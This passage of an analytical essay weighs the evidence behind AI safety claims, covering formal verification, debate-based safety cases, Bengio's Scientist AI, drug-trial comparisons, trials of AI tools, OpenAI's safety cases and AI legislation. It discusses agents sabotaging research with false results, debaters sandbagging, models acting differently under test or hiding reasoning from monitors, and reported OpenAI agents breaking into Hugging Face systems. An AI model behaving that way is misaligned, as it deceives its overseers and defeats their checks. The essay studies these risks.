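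These replies work well for the robot, which could test its brakes at walking pace every morning. They are weaker for the dangers that motivated the framework. Nobody knows a useful limit on how people might respond to a very persuasive AI, so a cautious world model would have to allow almost any response, and no proof of safety would be possible. The list of known pathogens leaves out new ones. A monitor helps only if the mistake becomes visible while there is still time to act, which is doubtful when a failure is sudden and irreversible.

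Ammann accepts much of the objection. She writes that as AI takes over proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design devices and prove them safe, with non-AI methods checking the proofs. It acknowledges that these proofs would also depend on a world model. Moving the problem to the assumptions can still be progress, because it is much easier to test the assumption that a robot's brakes work than to test its controller in every possible warehouse.

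*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, November 2026) proves a limit on verifying agents made by connecting a language model to a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent has limited memory and running time, an algorithm can always predict this, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

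The paper's title overstates its theorem, which rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every agent. A cautious checker can still approve the agents it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some safe ones. Similarly, programmers have verified compilers and operating systems even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct.

Franco and Gershenson also prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. This result may matter more in practice. For example, suppose one agent is allowed to read secrets but not to contact outsiders, and another is allowed to contact outsiders but not to read secrets. Neither can leak the secrets alone, but together they can. A guarantee for one agent therefore covers a team only if the world model includes the other agents.

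### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK government's agency for ambitious research. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, designed it. He planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids and supply chains behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its actions against a world model. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to allow powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

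In November 2025 the programme cancelled its plan to train specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million for this into software tools for building models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills. The agency later dropped its second round of funding for physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

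The programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity. Eight new projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. Earlier projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end. The team on one of these projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

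This brings the programme closer to what its critics already accepted, since Hatfield-Dodds favours formal verification for software. But the programme gave the speed of AI progress as its reason for changing course, not a failure to build good world models. The change is therefore little evidence about whether guarantees for physical systems are possible, though the programme is unlikely to produce a large demonstration of them.

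### A safety case based on debate

Debate is a way to train AI without writing a mathematical definition of harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent's work may be too difficult for people to check, so the developers train it in a game between two AI debaters. One argues for an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They then break up one of these claims in the same way, and repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person, or a model that imitates a person, to judge.

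If each claim rests on ten others and the argument is 12 levels deep, it has a trillion final claims, but a debate follows only one path of 12 steps through it. Proponents hope that a debater who lies anywhere in the argument will lose, because a skilled opponent will steer the debate towards the lie. An earlier theorem supports this for debaters with unlimited computing power. If they play perfectly under the right rules, a judge with little time could correctly settle questions whose full justification is exponentially long.

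Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can make an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published debate rules designed to prevent this. The researchers proved that under these rules an honest debater can win with roughly as much computing power as its opponent, provided the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its supporting claims don't change the conclusion.

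The safety case needs several other premises, and Buhl and colleagues are unusually open about which ones lack support:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Good debaters can exist without unrealistic amounts of computing | Proof |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every branch of the argument | Proof |
| Small errors in probabilities don't change the answers | None given |
| Training has levelled off | Observation of the training run |
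| The debaters are not holding back winning strategies | No reliable method known |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates, especially on questions with known answers |
| The model that imitates the judges does so faithfully | Tests of whether it is capable of deception |

Training can reinforce only the strategies a model tries, so a dishonest debater could deliberately hide an argument from people by never using it. A theorem about the best way to play the debate game isn't useful if the model has learned to play badly on purpose.

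In experiments, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far it hasn't done so when the information gap was smaller. This limits how far the results apply to an AI that is better at research than its judges, since it may have the same data and understand it better.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only that the agent gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time. If this fraction is 0.1% and the agent takes 10,000 actions before the developers intervene, they should expect up to about ten bad ones. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent could choose and coordinate these actions to do as much damage as possible. Ten bad actions might be tolerable if it takes 100 to cause a disaster, but not if a single one is enough.

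They therefore put the agent in an offline data centre, which might run for 12 hours before a reset, and keep training the agent while it works. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument for safety from the sketch. They have only early ideas for situations in which one mistake could be catastrophic, where theoretical guarantees would be most valuable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the broader concern that safety cases about AI systems' goals tend to justify a system after developers have built it, whereas older industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

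### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train an AI that has no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. His proposed "Scientist AI" would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he summarised the idea as getting safety by building in honesty. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that neural networks are difficult to prove safe, so most attempts at safety by design either avoid them or depart from the usual way of training leading models. Bengio's approach departs from the usual training.

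One proposed guarantee concerns how the system treats what people write. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company says its product is safe, the training data record only that the company said so. The system has to judge for itself whether the product is safe. It is meant to explain human claims, including self-serving ones, rather than learn to imitate them.

Training also never rewards Bengio's system for what happens after people read its predictions. A predictor might announce that a bank will fail, causing customers to withdraw their money and the bank to fail. If developers rewarded predictions that came true after publication, they could teach the predictor to cause bank runs. Bengio's system would learn only from a fixed set of past data. When the system is in use, a guardrail would withhold any answer that the system itself predicts would raise the risk of a specified harm too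 much.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far they are from ideal Bayesian reasoning about the data. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then

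P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. It is difficult to show that R and C are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 people gradually, it might have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

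The paper gives this number only for a sense of scale, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small almost entirely because the example treats the mistakes as independent. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 in some band doesn't recognise slow manipulation at all. It could make all 10,000 mistakes for that reason, and R would then be at least one in 1,000. The same problem arises when two safety arguments share a flaw.

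Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate R or C in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is tiny by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it. Sampling untrained networks wouldn't work either, because almost none predict well enough to fall in the bands that matter. The argument for a small C is that training doesn't directly reward danger. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if something it rewards happened to go with danger.

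The guarantee also requires that an ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. This could fail if the data contained too little information about a hazard, or if small risks added up. If each answer raised the odds of harm by 0.1% and these increases compounded, 10,000 answers would multiply the odds by about 22,000. The paper therefore assumes separately that the whole sequence of answers is safe.

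It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, several predictors working together, or agents built on top of a predictor. It also lacks a finished method for converting ordinary text into the required form. It does propose tests of some premises, such as whether the predictor gives consistent answers when someone rephrases a question.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, sensibly describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also quotes a LawZero research director who calls Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring other advanced systems, a claim that goes well beyond the theorem. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core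 components at scale, which could begin to test the assumptions.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit, wants to estimate how a neural network behaves by analysing its internal workings, even when nobody can prove the answer. Its method is the heuristic argument, which is weaker than a proof and treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022).

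Suppose a network does something catastrophic only if two internal conditions both hold, and each holds for one input in 10,000. If nobody knows of a connection, the estimate for both is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Suppose a system fails only when two conditions hold together, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A heuristic estimate that treats the conditions as independent puts the chance of failure at 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure to support that figure. If a researcher then notices that both conditions respond to the same feature of the input, so that the second holds half the time when the first does, the estimate rises to 1 in 20,000, which is 5,000 times as high. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic estimate can always change when someone finds a connection that earlier researchers missed.

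A record of accuracy gives people a reason to trust such estimates, and only observation can supply one. Researchers can check the estimates against sampling for fairly common behaviours, but for extremely rare ones they have to assume that the method remains accurate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several methods on small language models. One method extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and another searched for inputs that produced the rare output and then corrected for the bias introduced by the search. Both did better than simple sampling. The search method did best, although it relies less on understanding the model.

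If heuristic arguments worked for large models, they could also support other proposals. Buhl and colleagues suggest using them to judge whether a debater has really learned to play well or is holding something back. Making them work at that scale is still a distant goal. In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks that learned simple tasks. ARC's researchers then thought they more or less understood a network with 32 adjustable numbers, but they had not managed to understand one with 432.

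## Whether AI should meet the standard set for drugs

ARC's researchers could not explain a network with 432 adjustable numbers, and the leading AI models have many billions. Their developers are therefore in a position more like a drug company's than a bridge engineer's. Shen compared trusting a model on theoretical grounds with trusting an untested drug, and Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, also takes clinical research as the example that AI safety should follow. The argument behind the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

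1. The more harm a product could do, the stronger the evidence people should demand before relying on it.
2. Untested theory predicts poorly in complex systems that people only half understand.
3. AI models are systems of this kind.
4. So a theoretical argument alone does not justify releasing a model that could do serious harm.

### Objections to each premise

Navaie defends the first premise and adds that evidence should be stronger when the harm would be irreversible. The main objection is that waiting for evidence also causes deaths. If a driverless car is safer than a human driver, people die in crashes it would have prevented while its maker collects test miles.

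Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how quickly people would notice a mistake. Suppose a diagnostic model has a 90% chance of being good, in which case it saves 1,000 lives a year, and a 10% chance of being bad, in which case it costs 5,000 lives a year. Over ten years, the expected results are:

| Policy | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Release it at once and never notice if it is bad | 4,000 |
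| Run a one-year trial and release it only if it is good | 8,100 |
| Release it at once and withdraw it after a month if it is bad | about 8,960 |

The heart drugs in CAST belong in the first two rows, because doctors would hardly have noticed the extra deaths without a trial. A chatbot that gives obviously silly answers belongs in the third. The objection therefore holds for products whose faults show quickly and do limited damage, but not for the worst harms people fear from AI, which might be obvious at once yet impossible to reverse.

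The second premise fits the record of drug development, in which only about 10% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval. But that record is about theories of the body, and theories about other complicated things have done much better, as years of random testing on CompCert's verified stages showed. A defender can answer that CompCert was never half understood, because programmers wrote every line of it and could state exactly what it should do. This defense limits the premise to systems whose rules nobody wrote or has fully discovered, so it applies to AI models only if they are such systems.

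Developers can read every number in a model, change any of them and observe the effect, so in that respect they know far more about a model than biologists know about a body. But Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover a large model's abilities after training instead of designing them line by line. The third premise seems true of today's large models. It is false of some simpler AI systems, such as a controller that always brakes a robot in time, and could become false of large models if research on their internals succeeds.

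Even if all the premises are true, it doesn't follow that tests are enough, or that the tests must be randomized trials. Drug regulators sometimes do without a randomized control group, as under the plausible mechanism framework, but they still want to see what happens to patients.

### Where AI models differ from drugs

An AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and could then behave differently. Testers would therefore have to blind the model, just as researchers blind the patients in a drug trial. This problem makes tests weaker evidence, and makes theory and inspection of the model's internals more valuable.

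However, it isn't obvious which way the error goes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports on models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. These results are encouraging about ordinary misbehaviour, but they can't rule out a model that behaves well in both settings while waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

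A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas companies that build products on someone else's AI model may find that the model has changed without notice, as Lee and colleagues warn. This favours tests that people can easily repeat after every update. Theory is also needed to judge which old results still apply. The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that contain AI. Since 2024, its guidance has let a manufacturer describe changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and then make them without a new application. Its later plan for gene editors that differ only in their guide RNA is similar.

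Drugs also harm patients one at a time, whereas copies of an AI model can all fail together. Because the harm in CAST came one patient at a time, the investigators could stop after dozens of deaths, before millions more people took the drugs. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000, each independently of the others. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 26% chance of including at least one such death. Now suppose that on one day in 10,000, every copy of a model makes the same serious mistake, perhaps because they all misread the same event. The average failure rate per user is the same, but a one-day test has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching the problem, whether it has 3,000 users or 3 million. Testers therefore need to try more varied conditions, and they need theory about what could make all the copies fail at once.

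Copying also makes models much easier to test. Testers can give an instruction to one copy of a model, withhold it from an identical copy, and compare the two, which largely removes confounding for questions about the model itself. A doctor can't make the same comparison because one patient can't both receive a drug and go without it at the same time.

Whether a model helps radiologists find cancer depends on the radiologists and their patients, who can't be copied to compare results with and without the model. Randomized trials are therefore most useful for measuring how AI affects the people who use it, and much less useful for finding out whether a model has a hidden objective.

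### Accuracy without explanation

Some philosophers think that nobody needs to know how a model works if it has done well in good tests. Alex John London defended this view for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He pointed out that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain, as they did with aspirin for a century. Theories of disease have also often been wrong, so a rule that favours explainable models could lead doctors to choose a model with a plausible explanation over one with better results. London wanted developers to validate a model's accuracy for a particular task, and doctors to use it only for that task.

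In a well-known case from the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, recounts that a simpler model, whose rules people could read, had learned from the same records that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same thing and decided not to use it.

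The network's predictions were accurate, and they would have been just as accurate on new records from the same hospitals. But a hospital that followed them might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that was keeping them alive.

London could rightly answer that the researchers validated the wrong thing. They tested predictions about patients under the old policy, when they should have tested the new policy of sending some of them home. A randomized trial of the new policy would probably have revealed the mistake, but only by endangering patients. Reading the simpler model's rules revealed it without that risk. So an explanation can be a good reason to reject or repair a model before a trial, even if it is a poor substitute for one.

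Explanations also help with external validity, because a hospital with different patients or scanners can better judge whether another hospital's results apply if someone knows what the model responds to. London's insistence on narrow uses makes this less of a problem but doesn't remove it, since hospitals always differ somewhat.

The philosopher Juan Durán has a broader account of the evidence that can justify trust in an opaque system. He and Nico Formanek developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), and he later applied it to medical AI with Karin Jongsma. Their "computational reliabilism" holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them usually gives correct ones. Four things can show this:

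- **Verification and validation.** Developers have checked the program and compared its results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** The result holds up when someone changes the assumptions or uses a different model.
- **A history of success and failure.** People know how similar methods have performed before.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists have built and assessed the system, and its results fit with what they know.

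This is more demanding than a single accuracy score. It also uses theory, because experts judge results partly by what they know about causes. In the pneumonia case, it took medical knowledge to recognise that the rule about asthma was a mistake. Other models trained on the same records would tend to learn the same rule, so their agreement could have made it look robust.

The account is hardest to apply to a new kind of AI model, which has little track record and may surprise experts. It also sets no threshold for how often a process has to be right. Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable result doesn't by itself determine what a doctor should do, since a rare mistake may matter more in one decision than in another.

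### What randomized trials of AI have found

Regulators usually ask less of medical AI than of drugs. In the United States, manufacturers bring most medical devices that use AI to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which seldom requires a randomized trial. A few researchers have run large trials anyway.

One of the biggest clinical trials of AI is Sweden's MASAI study of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a program assigned each scan to one reader or two and highlighted suspicious areas. The ASCO Post reports that radiologists in this group had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false alarms.

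Finding more cancers is a surrogate endpoint, because some cancers would never have harmed the patient. The investigators' main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, give the final results for almost 106,000 women:

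| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction in later cancer diagnoses, but the trial doesn't establish one. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

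The investigators set out to test a weaker claim, that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more. In Mayo's terms, that claim passed with a severity of about 0.98, while the claim that AI support lowers the rate at all has a severity of only about 0.80. The weaker claim may be enough for a health service with too few radiologists, because it means one reader can often do the work of two without many more missed cancers. Interval cancers are still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which the trial was not designed to measure.

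In another trial, AI slowed programmers down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers in early 2025 and had them list 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but afterwards they still thought it had reduced the time by about 20%.

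These experts were predicting how tools they had chosen to use would affect their own work, and they were wrong about the direction of the effect. Their mistake supports the second premise of the drug argument rather well, although the sample of 16 was small and the result applied only to skilled programmers working on code they already knew.

The tools have since improved, and METR has struggled to repeat the trial. It began a second one in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) compares the results:

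| Programmers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but it considers the new data an unreliable measure of how much. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One person finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore tended to leave out the people and tasks that AI helps most, just as the parachute trial included only people at no real risk.

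Surveys avoid this problem but have a worse one, because they rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave lower figures than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how badly people had estimated such gains in 2025. Without a good control group, nobody can tell whether the staff were too cautious or everyone else was too optimistic.

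These trials are slow compared with the development of AI. MASAI enrolled its first patient in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. That delay is tolerable for a screening program that does one job and changes little. If the law required such a trial before every release of a general-purpose model, the developer would often have a better model by the time the trial ended. The trial also wouldn't help with rare catastrophes, for the same reasons that testing alone is weak against rare failures.

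### Safety cases instead of a single required test

Several industries require a safety case rather than a particular test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure as claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The developer might argue that the task needs certain skills and that the model lacks one of them, and offer the model's failures in tests of that skill as evidence. A proof, a randomized trial or an inspection of the model's internals could each be evidence for some claim. The debate safety case combined theorems, observations and premises that nobody could yet support.

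The flexibility of a safety case suits AI, for which no single test is enough. A safety case also helps critics see exactly which premise to attack. In sketches it published in 2024, Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. It wanted a safety case to be a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

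However, the person who writes a safety case usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the work on the safety case had been careless and had left many hazards unresolved. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they didn't look hard for dangers that this record didn't rule out.

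Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms what its authors already believed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns that AI companies could make the same mistake, because most published sketches of AI safety cases concern only the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by citing both its test results and the design choices they made to remove particular dangers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly objects that writing safety cases harms people's thinking, and he says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

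Classical safety cases also depend on premises that may fail for AI. Lee and colleagues explain that aviation engineers can list most of the ways a part could fail and then freeze the design. AI developers may discover a new ability after release, and they often have no agreed right answer against which to check a model's output. They may argue only that the model is no worse than the system people used before, which isn't reassuring if nobody established that the earlier system was safe.

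### OpenAI's safety cases

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI changed its procedures afterwards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to explain in a written "safety case" why they think a run is safe before they continue any leading-edge training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would also answer for the case in their performance reviews.

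Giving each reviewer a veto is a sensible precaution against confirmation bias, since one doubter can stop the run. It is less of a safeguard if all the reviewers want the run to go ahead, which is a risk because they all work for the company.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It describes three stages: a model is confined to research, then used by staff, then released to the public, with a safety review before each move. The company needs different evidence as the model advances. During training it can't rely on the model to behave well, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring. It has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated systems and reach the internet. This directly tests one of the main premises, that the isolation will hold, and the test is fairly severe if those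 models are really trying and are as capable as the one in training.

In September the company had called safety cases an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Two months was not enough time to reach that level of rigor.

Outsiders now check some of the premises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four organisations will work inside OpenAI, with access that may include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether a model could secretly work against the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training didn't reward this behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it while staff were using them, and that it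 would show in their reasoning. If the first claim were false, the other three would still offer some protection, but a model very good at hiding its reasoning could defeat them all.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may have to trust Apollo's judgement without seeing all the evidence behind it, but this is still better than the norm in the field. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%.

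### Evidence that the law requires

Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company, which may not sell a drug until a regulator accepts the evidence that it works. No such rule applies to general-purpose AI models in the European Union or the United States.

The EU comes closer. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes trying to make it misbehave and documenting the attempts. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

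Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer should write a report, close to a safety case, that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable, how much margin for error there is and what would make the explanation fail. The developer should also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no one qualified can be found. The developer sends the report to the Commission but doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

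OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company tries to meet the EU rules and a Californian transparency law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models that only its staff use, if these might evade oversight. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on this approach, in which developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. This makes their promises public but lets them choose much of the evidence.

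American federal law has no equivalent for AI yet. The heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that includes internal and external safety audits, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules, though a divided government makes it uncertain what will pass.

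The proposals differ mainly in who must prove what:

| Proposal | Evidence or oversight | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and transparency reports | The developer, unless the government blocks a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Government evaluation | The government, which must approve an advanced model first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The developer, unless the government blocks a dangerous model |
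| Anthropic's draft bill | Risk tests, published safety plans and regular outside reviews | The developer, unless a federal judge halts the model |

Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the audits and reports in the version of the FRONTIER Act that its sponsors introduced in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and also covers the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to third parties, which would give developers a reason to look for evidence even if no regulator had requested it.

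Anthropic's proposal is furthest from drug law. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report such a danger within 72 hours. Because the government would need evidence of danger to stop a model, a developer with weak evidence of safety could still release one, whereas drug law would delay release until the evidence improved.

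The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does, but requiring approval doesn't settle what evidence should be enough. The FDA can ask for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" because researchers broadly agree on what a good trial is. An AI regulator would have to decide how much weight to give red-team results, safety cases and evidence from a model's internals, and researchers don't yet agree on that.
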